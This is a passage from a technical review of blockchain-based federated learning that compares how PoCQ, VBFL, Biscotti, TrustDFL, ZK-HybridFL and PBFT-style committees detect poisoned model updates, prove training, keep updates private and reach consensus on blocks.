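### PoCQ's tests of size and direction

PoCQ also compares updates with each other, but a small committee does this and votes on each update. The earlier version of the paper measured only the length of the update, ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all parameters. The verifying worker, which also trains, rejected a trainer's update if it was more than 4 times as long as the worker's own.

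Abed and colleagues tested this on three sets of images: MNIST, abdominal CT scans, and PathMNIST, which contains pictures of colon tissue in nine classes. There were 20 nodes, and in the attack runs four of them added Gaussian noise with variance 1 to their parameters. To make the nodes' data uneven, they divided each class at random using a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how even the shares are. At α = 0.1 the shares are very uneven. The paper calls α = 1.0 IID, though this still leaves clear differences between nodes. After 100 rounds, accuracy on PathMNIST was:

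| Method | α = 1.0, no attackers | α = 1.0, four attackers | α = 0.1, no attackers | α = 0.1, four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended averaging | 79.9% | 17.4% | 27.0% | 17.2% |
| LBFL | 79.7% | 75.4% | 40.3% | 20.4% |
| VBFL | 80.0% | 61.0% | 58.0% | 31.9% |
| PoCQ, earlier version | 80.1% | 79.0% | 73.4% | 66.0% |

The methods also exclude nodes that fail the test too often. Across the three datasets and three values of α, they judged 36 malicious nodes and 144 honest ones. Precision is the share of excluded nodes that were malicious.

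| Method | Malicious nodes excluded, of 36 | Honest nodes excluded, of 144 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ, earlier version | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| VBFL | 36 | 43 | 46% |
| LBFL | 28 | 62 | 31% |

PoCQ excluded all 36 malicious nodes by round 6, the first round in which it allows exclusions, and most of its mistakes came near the end of training. VBFL took about 25 rounds on average, partly because it blacklists a node only after six bad rounds. LBFL excluded many honest nodes within the first ten rounds.

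These are good results for PoCQ, but its test is unusually well suited to catching this attack. In a model with 1.66 million parameters, noise with variance 1 has a length of about √1,663,370 ≈ 1,290. An honest update could be that long only if a typical parameter moved by about a whole unit, and trained parameters are mostly much smaller than that. Almost any limit on length would catch this noise. Sign flipping would have passed the test, because multiplying an update by −1 doesn't change its length.

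The current version adds a test of direction and looks at size layer by layer. A layer is one of the successive stages of calculation in a model, and PoCQ's classifier has four. For update i and layer l, the size ratio is

rᵢₗ = ‖Δᵢₗ‖ / medianⱼ ‖Δⱼₗ‖

where the median is over the peers' updates that the committee holds. A layer is out of range if its ratio is above 2.5 (too large) or below 0.1 (too small to come from real training). One odd layer isn't enough for rejection, because the limit is two of the four layers. The direction test uses the cosine of the angle between the update and the peers' median update m:

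cos = (Δᵢ · m) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖m‖)

The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The update fails if the cosine is below −0.1, meaning the angle is more than about 96 degrees. This limit is lenient, since an update can be slightly more than a right angle away from everyone else's and still pass.

For example, suppose each of the four layers has one parameter and the peers' median update is (0.40, 0.80, 2.00, 0.50).

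| Update | Changes in the four layers | Size ratios | Cosine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, unusual data | 0.50, 0.90, 1.20, 1.50 | 1.25, 1.13, 0.60, 3.00 | 0.83 | Passes; one layer out of range |
| Random noise | 5.0, −12.0, 6.0, −9.0 | 12.5, 15, 3, 18 | 0.00 | Fails on size |
| Sign-flipped | −0.42, −0.76, −2.10, −0.45 | 1.05, 0.95, 1.05, 0.90 | −1.00 | Fails on direction |
| Old update with tiny changes | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 | 1.00 | Fails on size |
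| Crafted to look normal | 0.20, 0.45, 1.10, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.56, 0.55, 0.50 | 1.00 | Passes |

The noise passes the direction test, as random noise almost always will in a large model, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one. Each test therefore catches an attack that the other misses. The crafted update passes both tests. It moves the model in the right direction but only about half as far, so enough attackers sending such updates would slow down training without looking unusual.

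In the current version, Abed and colleagues ran 20 nodes, four of them malicious, for 50 rounds on PathMNIST and tested five poisoning attacks, including sign flipping, LIE and Fang. They compared PoCQ with undefended averaging, VBFL, LBFL, Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. PoCQ had the best overall accuracy of the blockchain systems and excluded far fewer honest updates and nodes than VBFL and LBFL.

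The paper's conclusion claims that PoCQ outperforms the other blockchain systems, but not the robust rules. The robust rules had an advantage in this comparison because they used the updates of all the nodes at once, while each PoCQ committee sees only a few. A group willing to let every participant collect every update might do as well with a simple median and no voting.

LIE updates passed PoCQ's tests when the data were non-IID. This is a limit of the approach more than of the thresholds, because a test of size and direction can only reject updates outside the range of honest ones. Abed and colleagues report that, with four attackers among 20 nodes, such attacks harmed the model less than rejecting honest updates did, but that the margin narrows as the share of attackers grows.

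### Why honest trainers look malicious

In the earlier version's results, uneven data harmed undefended averaging as much as a fairly serious attack. With no attackers, its accuracy fell from 79.9% at α = 1.0 to 27.0% at α = 0.1, where the data were more uneven. Uneven data also make the tests less reliable.

The tests of an update's content all measure how far it differs from either what works on the verifying worker's data or what most other trainers sent. Poisoned updates differ in this way, but so do honest updates trained on unusual data.

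Suppose a trainer has only images of the digits 5 to 9, and a verifying worker has only 0 to 4. The trainer's model has lost some of its accuracy on the digits missing from its training data, and scores 30% on the verifying worker's images. The verifying worker's own one-epoch model scores 98%. Under VBFL's test, the gap between the two accuracies (vad) is 0.68, which is above the 0.08 threshold, so the vote is Negative. But federated learning is meant to combine such models, and the rejected trainer may be the only source of the digits 5 to 9.

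The geometric tests have a similar problem. A trainer whose data covers only a few classes pushes the model towards those classes, especially in the last layer, where the model chooses between classes. Its update may be longer than the others in that layer and point in a different direction. PoCQ's allowance for one odd layer and its lenient limit on direction help here, but attackers can also use any allowance made for honest outliers.

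Uneven data let a LIE attacker move further from the honest average. Baruch and colleagues' example uses a shift of 1.75 standard deviations. Suppose the honest trainers change a parameter by +0.10 on average. If their standard deviation is 0.10, the attacker can submit 0.10 − 1.75 × 0.10 = −0.075. If uneven data double the standard deviation, the attacker can submit −0.25.

In the earlier version of PoCQ, repeated mistaken rejections can permanently exclude an honest node. Each node has a reputation between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. After each round, the new reputation is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the committee's verdict, which runs from −1 to +1. A second step then adjusts it for how the node voted. A rejected trainer earns nothing for its votes, so this step multiplies its reputation by 0.8 again. If the committee unanimously rejects an honest node with a reputation of 1 three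 rounds in a row, its reputation falls to 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.48, then to 0.15, then to 0. The system permanently excludes nodes below 0.1, so the node's data are lost.

Abed and colleagues give the example of a hospital wrongly excluded because its patient population is rare. They say a longer warm-up period before exclusions begin, or a lower cut-off, would reduce such mistakes, but they chose settings that favour security. This seems like a bad trade-off for a medical model. Including hospitals with unusual patients is one of the main reasons to train together, and a model trained without their data could do badly on those patients while its average accuracy still looks fine.

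Some systems give doubtful updates less weight instead of rejecting them. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-Assisted Federated Learning*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025) weight each node's update by the node's reputation, which is based on the quality of its models as verifiable by other nodes. They report up to 56.12% higher accuracy than traditional blockchain-based federated learning under poisoning. The earlier version of PoCQ also uses reputations as weights.

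Weighting by reputation also removes the incentive to exaggerate the number of examples, so trainer A would gain no influence by claiming 9,100. But it ignores honest counts too. If A, B and C had equal reputations, the new global model would be 0.57, the plain average, instead of 0.64. A trainer with rare data would still lose influence, but more slowly.

### What a good score can't show

Quality tests don't stop free-riders who copy good updates, so PoCQ has other checks. It catches exact copies by looking them up on the ledger, and its lower limit on size is meant to catch free-riders who resend an old update with small changes. In Abed and colleagues' experiments, the system removed two of the four free-riders who tried this. It caught none of another four who copied a neighbour's current update and altered it slightly.

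The altered copies hardly harmed the model. Accuracy was 77.20%, compared with 77.59% without any cheating, since the copies stayed close to honest updates.

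## Proofs of training, and keeping updates private

A verifying worker has to see an update to test it, and an update can reveal the data it came from. Trainers who joined because their data would stay with them therefore have a reason to hide their updates from verifiers. Designers have tried to solve this with proofs that don't require access to the data and with ways to test an update while it is masked.

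### How an update reveals its data

Shayan and colleagues explain the basic leak in their paper on Biscotti. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input h by a table of weights W to produce its output h′. To train the layer, a device has to work out how the error E changes with each weight. The result, the layer's gradient, is

dE/dW = (dE/dh′) · h

The first factor holds one number per output, and the second is the layer's input. In the first layer, that input is the training example, so each row of the layer's gradient is the example multiplied by a single number.

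Suppose a training image has four pixels with brightness 0, 51, 204 and 255, and the number for one output is −0.01. That row of the gradient is then 0, −0.51, −2.04, −2.55. Anyone who sees the row can rescale it so that the entry furthest from zero becomes 255, which gives back 0, 51, 204 and 255. If the brightest pixel had been 180 instead, the recovered picture would be too bright but still recognisable.

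Real updates are harder to read. A trainer averages over many examples and takes many steps, so the rows become blends of several images. Attackers can instead guess an example, calculate the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until the result is close to the real gradient. *Federify* (Keshavarzkalhori, Pérez-Solà and colleagues, 2023) also lists less ambitious attacks, which only find out whether a particular record was in the training data, or what a client's data have in common. If the client is a cancer clinic, an attacker may only want to know whether somebody's record was there.

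Sending finished parameters instead of gradients gives limited protection. Taherpour and Wang note that their system, *ZK-HybridFL*, never discloses gradients and that reconstruction from parameters is much noisier. But the global model is public too, so anyone can subtract it from a trainer's model. With the default settings, the difference is the sum of five gradient steps at a known step size. Taherpour and Wang acknowledge the remaining risk and leave stronger protection to future work.

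VBFL and BFLC store whole updates in their blocks, so a trainer cannot withdraw an update, and attacks invented later can still extract private data from it. Storing only a hash in the block is better, but anyone who fetches the update to check it can keep a copy.

### What a proof of training covers

A verifying worker would not need to test the training indirectly if the trainer could prove that it trained correctly. Most designs use a zk-SNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof that takes a single message. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) defines it by three algorithms:

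- Setup takes the calculation and produces a proving key and a verification key.
- Prove takes the proving key, the public inputs and the private inputs (the "witness"), and produces a proof.
- Verify takes the verification key, the public inputs and the proof, and outputs 1 for valid or 0 for invalid.

An honest prover always passes, and somebody without a suitable witness has only a negligible chance of passing.

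Software first has to translate the training into simple equations, each with at most one multiplication. Take trainer C from the earlier example, whose model has a single parameter w. Suppose the model predicts p = w · x for an input x, the right answer is y, the error is half the squared difference between p and y, and the step size is 0.1. One step of training is then:

- p = w · x
- g = (p − y) · x
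- w′ = w − 0.1 · g

C starts from the global model, w = 0.50, and has one private example, x = 2 and y = 2. This gives p = 1.0, g = −2 and w′ = 0.70, the value C honestly sent back in the first table. The old and new parameters, w and w′, are public, while x, y, p and g stay private.

A zk-SNARK combines all the equations into one claim about polynomials and tests it at a secret random point. If even one equation is wrong, the two sides of the claim differ almost everywhere, so the test almost certainly fails. This is why checking is fast even if the calculation was long. The setup is the weak spot. Anyone who knows the secret point can forge proofs, so whoever chose it must destroy it.

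*TrustDFL* applies this to a whole round of training. A participant who wants a model publishes the model's structure, starting parameters, number of epochs and learning rate on IPFS and puts the hash on the chain. Each trainer fetches the model, trains it, and produces a proof covering the forward pass (computing the predictions) and the backward pass (computing the gradients). The starting parameters are public inputs and the training data are the witness. The aggregator proves the combination in the same way.

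The proof shows that the trainer knows some data that turn the published starting model into the submitted one under the prescribed training. It doesn't show that the data are real, relevant to the task or correctly labelled. C can therefore pick a result first and invent data that lead to it. To submit −0.10, the harmful value from the first section, C makes up an example with x = 1 and y = −5.5. Then p = 0.5, g = 6 and w′ = −0.10, so every equation holds and the proof is valid.

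A real classifier gives an attacker less freedom because its labels come from a fixed list, but the attacker can still swap them. The system could make trainers commit to a dataset before the first round so that they cannot invent new data each round, but that dataset could still be fake.

The *TrustDFL* paper lists resistance to poisoning as one of its results. In its experiments, ten nodes trained a multi-layer perceptron, a simple type of neural network, on four standard image datasets, and two of the nodes submitted random numbers as their results. A proof of training rules out random submissions almost by definition, so the experiment provides little evidence of resistance to poisoned data. The researchers simulated the smart contracts with C++ scripts, on a private chain whose proof-of-work puzzle was set to minimal difficulty.

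TrustDFL doesn't keep updates private either. The proof leaks nothing, but the updates are stored on IPFS, and everyone on the chain can read the hashes needed to retrieve them.

### Proving the combination

Proving that an aggregator combined the updates correctly takes much less computation than proving the training, because combining them is only a weighted sum. In *zkFL* (2023), each client sends the aggregator its unencrypted update, an encrypted copy, the random number it used for the encryption, and a signature. The aggregator adds up the updates and proves that it did so correctly. Block producers check the proof and put a hash of the encrypted global update on the chain. Before the next round, the clients look for that hash and train only if it is there.

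This saves the clients from checking the proof themselves, and the block producers never see an update. But the aggregator sees every update, so clients have to trust it with their privacy. As in *zkFL-Health*, a correct sum of poisoned updates still passes verification.

In Federify, nobody sees an individual update. A smart contract combines the updates while they are encrypted, using a scheme in which adding two encrypted numbers gives their sum, still encrypted. The "model owners" who pay for the training each hold part of the decryption key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to decrypt the total. Each owner also proves that it did its part of the decryption correctly.

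Keshavarzkalhori and colleagues can prove the training as well, because their model, a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, is very simple. It stores only the mean and variance of each feature in each class. Each trainer proves that it calculated these values correctly from a private batch of data and encrypted them with the right key.

Even this takes a lot of computing. With 15 features, the model has 30 parameters per class, and the files needed to make a proof for a batch of 500 examples take up 6.62 gigabytes. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could handle 15 features with up to 1,000 examples, but beyond that the researchers needed 64 gigabytes.

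Proving that the arithmetic is correct also doesn't guarantee a good model. Federify averages the trainers' variances, which understates the true variance when their means differ. Suppose two clinics of equal size measure blood pressure, with means of 110 and 150 and a variance of 100 each. The contract calculates a mean of 130 and a variance of 100, but the combined data has a variance of 500.

Keshavarzkalhori and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data can get through. They suggest inspecting a trainer's data if something goes wrong, though the trainer would have to hand it over. Verifying workers cannot run the quality tests from the previous section because the updates are encrypted. The reward depends on quality indirectly, since trainers earn more the closer their parameters are to the global ones, but this also pays less to honest trainers with unusual data.

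Federify has two further weaknesses. Its encrypted updates stay on a public chain, so if enough model owners collude, or somebody steals enough of their keys, they can decrypt any trainer's past updates. Also, Keshavarzkalhori and colleagues write that a prover must not run the setup alone, but in their system a single moderator does, and the moderator may be a model owner, who could then forge proofs about its own decryptions.

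### Proving a test result instead

Proofs of training for neural networks require a lot of computation. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain* (2023), most earlier schemes needed too much to be usable on deep models, and one that did verify training supported only linear regression. The paper's scheme splits the calculation into smaller parts, proves each one separately, and adds proofs that each part's output is the next part's input. It also adds noise to the gradients for privacy.

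*ZK-HybridFL* requires each trainer to publish its model and prove how well it does on a private batch of test data, which is easier than proving that the training was done correctly. The trainer first commits to the model and the test batch, using 48 bytes for each. Then it runs the model on the batch and publishes the predictions, the loss (a measure of error) and a proof that these are correct. Other nodes check the proof, and new blocks build on the models with the lowest loss. Taherpour and Wang prefer private test data because trainers could tune their models to a public test set, and because repeated scores on a public set can reveal something about the training data.

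They measured the cost for a batch of 10 examples, on a 16-core processor and on an Nvidia A100 graphics card:

| Model | Parameters | Proving, processor | Proving, graphics card | Proving key | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small perceptron | 3,600 | 3.2 s | 0.51 s | 0.16 GB | 0.021 s |
| GRU, predicts the next word | 29,000 | 360 s | 44 s | 4.3 GB | 0.108 s |
| MobileNetV2, classifies images | 1.3 million | 665 s | 76 s | 31 GB | 0.095 s |

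Checking a proof takes little computation in every case, which matters on a blockchain because every node has to do it. Proving is the bottleneck, and the reported time for the largest model, MobileNetV2, is probably too low. Taherpour and Wang say that proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations. By their count, MobileNetV2 needs about 300 times as many operations per example as the GRU, but its proof took less than twice as long. At the GRU's rate, the MobileNetV2 proof would take more than a day on the processor. Either the operation count or the reported time seems to be wrong.

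Taherpour and Wang avoid waiting for the proof by letting trainers start the next round while their hardware is still computing it. But for MobileNetV2, a round of training takes 24 to 30 seconds and the proof takes 76 seconds, so a trainer with one graphics card falls about 50 seconds further behind every round. The trainer would need at least three cards to keep up.

The system doesn't prove the training itself because, by the same measurements, the proofs would take much longer than a round. For the GRU, a proof takes about 4.4 seconds per example on the graphics card, and each round uses 250 examples by default (five training steps with 50 examples each). Proving only the forward pass for all of them would take about 18 minutes. The backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation, so a full proof might take nearly an hour, compared with about 46 seconds for a round with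 the GRU.

A test on 10 examples is also a very noisy measure of quality. By the formula from the previous section, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. The trainer also picks the examples, so it can choose easy ones or make some up. Taherpour and Wang recognise this problem and let any node run the published model on 400 public images and challenge it if the loss differs from the stated loss by more than 0.01.

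That threshold is so tight that honest trainers would often exceed it if their data were unusual or their 10 examples happened to be hard. The check also brings back the public test set that the design was meant to avoid. Taherpour and Wang rely on dishonest trainers losing part of their stake after a successful challenge, but elsewhere in the paper they say that the system does not penalise whoever submitted an invalid block.

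In simulations with 15 nodes, *ZK-HybridFL* reached about 99% accuracy on handwritten digits when 5% of the nodes were attackers and 88% when 30% were. The accuracy of ChainFL, which tests models on a public dataset, fell from 70% to 50%. The attackers added noise to their updates and the researchers divided the data evenly, so the results don't show how the system would handle crafted updates or honest trainers with unusual data.

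### Running the training again

A simpler way to check a calculation is to repeat it. Proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, applies this idea to training. The trainer saves the model at regular intervals and records which examples it used and in what order. A verifier picks some of the intervals, reruns each from the model saved at its start, and checks that the result is close to the next saved model. This takes only a fraction of the computation of the original training.

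The results only have to be close, not identical, because computers round numbers. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics cards add numbers in different orders, so the results of two honest runs gradually diverge. Attackers soon exploited this tolerance. They started from a finished model they had not trained, invented a series of saved models leading up to it, and altered the training examples slightly so that each interval appeared valid. This could take less computation than real training.

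Newer systems therefore try to make the arithmetic exactly reproducible. Verde, from the company Gensyn, sends the same job to several providers and uses a library that fixes the order of operations, so honest providers get identical results on different hardware. They can then compare hashes instead of whole models. If two providers disagree, a referee compares the hashes of their intermediate results to find where they first differ. In a job with 1,000 steps, it takes about ten comparisons to find the step. The referee then finds the first differing operation within that step in the same way and redoes only that operation. The result is right as long as at least one provider is honest.

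Comparing hashes only works if honest results match to the last bit. The same is true when committees vote on fingerprints of results, as in *DICE*.

Running the job twice roughly doubles the computation, which is still far less than a zero-knowledge proof requires. But every provider needs the same training data, so this method works for public or shared data and not for hospital records, because a second hospital would need the first one's patient data to rerun its training. The referee needs less data than the providers, but it may still need some training examples if the disputed step uses them directly.

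### Testing an update in disguise

Shayan and colleagues took another approach with Biscotti. Verifying workers still test the updates, but they only see them with noise added, and the noise is gone by the time the updates enter the global model. A round goes as follows:

1. A trainer calculates its update, collects random noise from several other participants, called noisers, and adds it to the update.
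2. Verifying workers compare the masked updates using Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one. With the default settings, each verifying worker compares 70 updates and keeps the 37 that are closest to their neighbours.
3. If a majority of verifying workers sign off on an update, the trainer splits the unmasked version into shares and distributes them among a group of aggregators.
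4. The aggregators work out the sum of the updates and put it in a new block, without seeing any single update.

The verifying workers have to be sure that the masked update they test matches the unmasked one that goes into the model. Biscotti makes this possible with commitments that anyone can combine. In a simplified version, the commitment to a number m is 3 to the power of m. An update of 2 has the commitment 9, and noise of 3 and 1 has the commitments 27 and 3. The masked update is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and its commitment is 729, which equals 9 × 27 × 3. A verifying worker can do this multiplication without knowing the update or the noise. The real system uses arithmetic that makes it impractical to work out a number from its commitment.

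The trainer must not be able to choose the noise, because the system later removes it and a harmful change hidden by the noise would then take effect. For example, C could mask its harmful change of −0.60 with noise of +0.80, so that the verifying workers would see a harmless-looking +0.20. Every participant therefore commits to its noise for all rounds before training starts. A random draw based on the trainer's secret key and the last block decides whose noise the trainer must use, and a proof lets the verifying workers check the draw.

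The shares work because adding points on two polynomials at the same x gives a point on their sum. Suppose one trainer's update has two parameters, 2 and 5. The trainer turns them into the line 2 + 5x and gives four aggregators one point each, at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. These are 7, 12, 17 and 22. A second trainer has the parameters 1 and −3, so its points are −2, −5, −8 and −11. Each aggregator adds its two numbers and publishes the sum, which gives 5, 7, 9 and 11. Any two of these sums are enough to find the line 3 + 2x, so everybody learns that the updates add up to 3 and 2. But any two aggregators that pool their original points can also reconstruct each trainer's update. In Biscotti, half of the aggregators can do this if they collude.

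The block contains the sum, the new global model, the commitments to the individual updates and the verifying workers' signatures. Anyone can multiply the commitments to check the sum, so Biscotti proves that the updates were combined correctly without a zk-SNARK and without publishing any individual update. This seems better than TrustDFL's approach for a group that cares mostly about privacy.

Shayan and colleagues tested Biscotti with 200 participants who trained a one-layer classifier with 7,850 parameters on MNIST. It reached 92% accuracy after 100 rounds, about the same as ordinary federated learning, but took 266.7 minutes instead of 20.8. In another run, 30% of the participants labelled every 1 as a 7, and with 26 verifying workers Biscotti converged as fast as ordinary federated learning does without attackers. The largest model Biscotti could train had 117,540 parameters, about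 a fourteenth as many as the classifier in VBFL. The researchers attribute this limit to the amount of communication.

The noise also makes the test worse, because it distorts the distances between updates that Multi-Krum relies on. Adding more noise to hide updates from the verifying workers therefore weakens the protection against poisoning.

Collusion is a bigger risk than Shayan and colleagues suggest. If all of a trainer's noisers work with one of the verifying workers, they can let that worker see the trainer's update by committing to zero noise or by telling the worker what noise they added. With 60 colluders among 200 participants of equal stake and five noisers per trainer, the chance of this is about 0.2% per round, which the researchers describe as negligible. But over 100 rounds, a given trainer has roughly a 15% chance that the colluders will see at least one of its updates.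 Using ten noisers would make this very unlikely, and the experiments suggest noisers add little to running time.

The chain stores the sum of 35 updates without any noise, because Shayan and colleagues found that leaving the noise in reduced accuracy. When they ran the reconstruction attack on the sums, individual images were harder to make out as more updates were combined, but a sum still showed what a typical member of a class looked like. This is harmless for handwritten digits. If a class contains only one person's photographs, as in face recognition, the attack can reveal what that person looks like, and the sum stays on the chain permanently.

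## How votes become an approved block

After the verifying workers judge the updates, the participants must agree on which updates count and which block everyone adds to the chain. The vote on updates is about their quality, while the choice of block only ensures that everyone holds the same record. That choice can go wrong even if the vote was sound.

In the earlier example, V1 and V3 approved T1's update and V2 rejected it. Suppose the producer P1 has a poor connection and receives only V2's vote in time. P1's block then lists no Positive votes and one Negative vote for T1, so devices that adopt it leave out the update. P2 has all three votes, and its block includes the update. Nobody has cheated and every signature is valid, but devices that adopt different blocks will train from different global models. They need a rule for choosing one block, which also determines which producer's record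 of the votes is used.

### Proof of work: the fastest producer wins

In BlockFL, Kim and colleagues' system, the producers check the updates and then race to solve a puzzle, and the winner's block becomes the next one. Chen and colleagues built a version of VBFL that uses this race, to compare it with their own rule. The verifying workers vote as usual and each producer adds up the votes, then tries to solve the puzzle. The first to solve it sends out its block, and the others check the signature, stop searching and adopt the block.

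The puzzle tests only speed. With three malicious devices out of 20 and equal hardware, malicious devices should win about 15 rounds in 100. Chen and colleagues ran this version once at each of two difficulty levels, and malicious devices won 6 rounds in one run and 10 in the other. Both counts are below 15, probably because devices refuse blocks from blacklisted producers. An attacker with faster hardware than the other devices would win more often.

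Abed and colleagues write that the field has since moved towards committees, because proof of work is too slow and uses too much computing for a process that needs frequent communication.

### VBFL: the producer with the most stake wins

VBFL has no race, because the block of the producer with the most accumulated rewards wins. The rewards per round, with a unit reward r, are:

| Role | Reward |
|---|---|
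| Trainer | passes over the data × training examples × r, if the update has at least as many Positive as Negative votes; otherwise 0 |
| Verifying worker | (signatures checked + votes cast) × r |
| Block producer | verifying workers' messages checked × r |

In the VBFL experiments, an accepted update earned hundreds of times as much stake as a round of verifying or producing blocks, so stake almost entirely reflects accepted training. Votes on updates in earlier rounds therefore determine whose block wins in the current round. A trainer whose noisy updates keep failing the vote gains no stake, so its block loses to almost any honest producer's.

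Under this rule, no malicious device produced the winning block in three experimental runs with three malicious devices out of 20. One could still have done so if all three producers in a round had been malicious, which a random draw would cause about once in 1,140 rounds.

However, the malicious devices in these runs were all bad trainers, the kind of attacker the stake rule is designed to stop. A device that trains honestly and cheats only when it produces a block would build up stake as fast as an honest one. *Robust softmax aggregation on blockchain based federated learning with convergence guarantee* (2023) similarly objects that malicious verifying workers behaved honestly in all but one of VBFL's experiments.

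Trainers can also inflate their stake, because they report their own number of examples and nobody can check it. A device with 3,000 images could claim 300,000 and send a good update. If the vote accepts the update, the device earns 1.5 million units, as much as an honest device earns from 100 accepted updates. It would then win nearly every time it drew the role of producer.

Chen and colleagues worry that a malicious producer could put false votes with forged signatures in its block, and they rely on the stake rule to keep such producers from winning. A more direct defence would be to include every signed vote in the block and have each device check the signatures, so that devices reject forged votes whoever produced the block. A producer could still leave out genuine votes, so the devices would also have to require a minimum number of them.

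In the experiments, the producers waited as long as necessary for each other's blocks. A real network needs a time limit. If the block backed by the most stake reaches only some producers in time, the chain forks.

### Voting with a quorum

Byzantine-fault-tolerant voting doesn't require anyone to trust the block's producer. With the best-known procedure, practical Byzantine fault tolerance (PBFT), a committee of ten can approve a block even if up to three members are malicious.

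1. **Pre-prepare.** The leader sends its proposed block to the other members. Each member checks the signature and makes sure it hasn't already accepted a different block for the same place in the chain.
2. **Prepare.** Each satisfied member sends everyone a signed message with the block's hash. A member that holds seven matching messages knows that no other block can get seven under this leader.
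3. **Commit.** The member then tells everyone that it has seen seven matching messages. Once it holds seven such commit messages, it adds the block to its chain, and the block is final.

The commit phase protects the block if the leader fails halfway through. The members then switch to a new leader, who asks them what they have seen and waits for seven replies. If any honest member has already added the block, seven members must have sent commit messages for it. At least four of those senders are among the seven who reply, and at least one of the four is honest, so the new leader learns about the block and has to propose it again.

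The number seven follows from two requirements. Let n be the number of members, f the largest number that may be malicious, and q the quorum. Malicious members may never reply, so the group cannot wait for more than n − f votes:

q ≤ n − f

Any two quorums share at least 2q − n members. If all the shared members were malicious, they could vote for one block in one quorum and a different block in the other. To rule this out, the overlap has to include at least one honest member:

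2q − n ≥ f + 1

Substituting the largest possible quorum, q = n − f, gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. The smallest such group has 3f + 1 members and a quorum of 2f + 1. With f = 3, the group has ten members and a quorum of seven.

| Quorum, out of 10 | Smallest overlap of two quorums | Can three malicious members get two blocks approved? | Can they stop all blocks by staying silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
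| 6 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 4 | No | No |
| 8 | 6 | No | Yes |

In a committee of seven honest and three malicious members with a quorum of six, a malicious leader can send one block to three honest members and a different block to three other honest members. The three malicious members vote for both, so each block gets six votes. With a quorum of seven, each block would need four honest votes. The two blocks together would need eight, but there are only seven honest members.

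The formula 2f + 1 gives a safe quorum only if the group has exactly 3f + 1 members. A group of twelve can tolerate only three malicious members (f = 3), so the formula gives a quorum of seven. But two quorums of seven might share just two members, both of whom could be malicious. A quorum of more than two-thirds, which is nine in a group of twelve, works for a group of any size.

### Voting on a block's quality

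The arithmetic also assumes that honest members vote the same way. They do if they only check hashes and signatures, but their votes can differ if each tests a model on its own data.

Rangwala and colleagues describe a variant called FL-PBFT that uses both kinds of check. The leader combines the updates and proposes the new global model. In the prepare phase, each member tests the model on its own data and sends its message only if the model passes. Suppose two of the ten members are malicious, and two honest hospitals have unusual patients on whom the new model does badly. Those two hospitals in effect count as faulty members, so the block gets six votes and fails, even though the group should be able to withstand three malicious members.

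FL-PBFT also gives members with better updates more weight in the final decision, so the limit on malicious members has to apply to their share of the total weight. For example, three malicious members out of ten are too many if they hold half the weight.

A shared test set avoids such disagreements, because all honest members get the same score. Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2020) use one in a scheme called Proof-of-Verifying, described in *Scalable and Communication-efficient Decentralized Federated Edge Learning with Multi-blockchain Framework*. The scheme is meant for settings such as a map company that wants vehicles to train a traffic model. The block producers are roadside radio units or base stations, which put down a deposit. The trainers vote for candidates, and those with the most votes form a group. One randomly chosen member leads the group, and the rest act as verifying workers.

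Each trainer sends its update to the nearest producer, which tests it on a small dataset from the company that set the task. An update qualifies if its accuracy is above a threshold. The producers send each other the updates they received and their signed results, compare them, and report to the leader, which is one of the producers. The leader puts the qualified updates into a block, which joins the chain only if more than two-thirds of the other producers agree. In Kang and colleagues' simulation, each training chain had 11 producers, so a leader needed the agreement of at least seven of the other ten.

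Kang and colleagues consider the scheme secure as long as no more than a third of the producers are malicious, but the limit is slightly lower. If three of nine voters are malicious and stay silent, the six honest ones make up exactly two-thirds, which is not enough to approve a block.

Such a quorum shows that the producers applied the company's test correctly, but if the test data are poor, they will all agree on a poor result. The scheme also depends on a "Global Trust Authority" that checks identities, manages keys and screens the candidates. *Robust softmax aggregation on blockchain based federated learning with convergence guarantee* objects that this dependence undermines the decentralisation the blockchain was supposed to provide. Kang and colleagues measured accuracy and running time with compressed updates, but did not measure how well the scheme stops poisoned updates.

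In BlockDFL, a single vote decides both which trainers' updates to use and which global update to approve, because each competing global update already contains a selection of trainers' updates. A small, randomly chosen committee uses PBFT's three phases to approve one global update before anyone adds the block, so the chain does not fork.

### BFLC: scores first, blocks afterwards

Li and colleagues distinguish systems that add a block before agreeing on it, as with proof of work, from those that agree first, such as BFLC.

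If each round takes k updates, BFLC puts the global model for round t in block t(k + 1) and that round's updates in the next k blocks. A smart contract counts the update blocks and starts combining the updates when there are enough. Trainers need only the latest model block. Older blocks are kept for checking and for recovery after a failure.

Li and colleagues discuss three ways to choose the next committee from the trainers with accepted updates. Choosing at random helps the model generalise, but malicious devices that behave normally for a while can join the committee. Choosing the highest scorers makes this harder for an attacker. The third option also considers factors such as connection speed, which takes some extra computing.

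Electing the committee by score can worsen the effects of uneven data, a drawback that Li and colleagues mention only briefly. Suppose most committee members have images of the digits 0 to 4. Trainers with the same digits get the highest scores and form the next committee, which again scores similar trainers highest. Devices with the digits 5 to 9 might never get a seat, and their updates would keep getting low scores.

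According to Li and colleagues, an honest majority on the first committee is enough to permanently keep malicious devices off the committee, since each committee admits only trainers whose updates it accepted. This holds for attackers who always send bad updates, but those who send good ones first can win seats, and their chances depend on how many of them there are.

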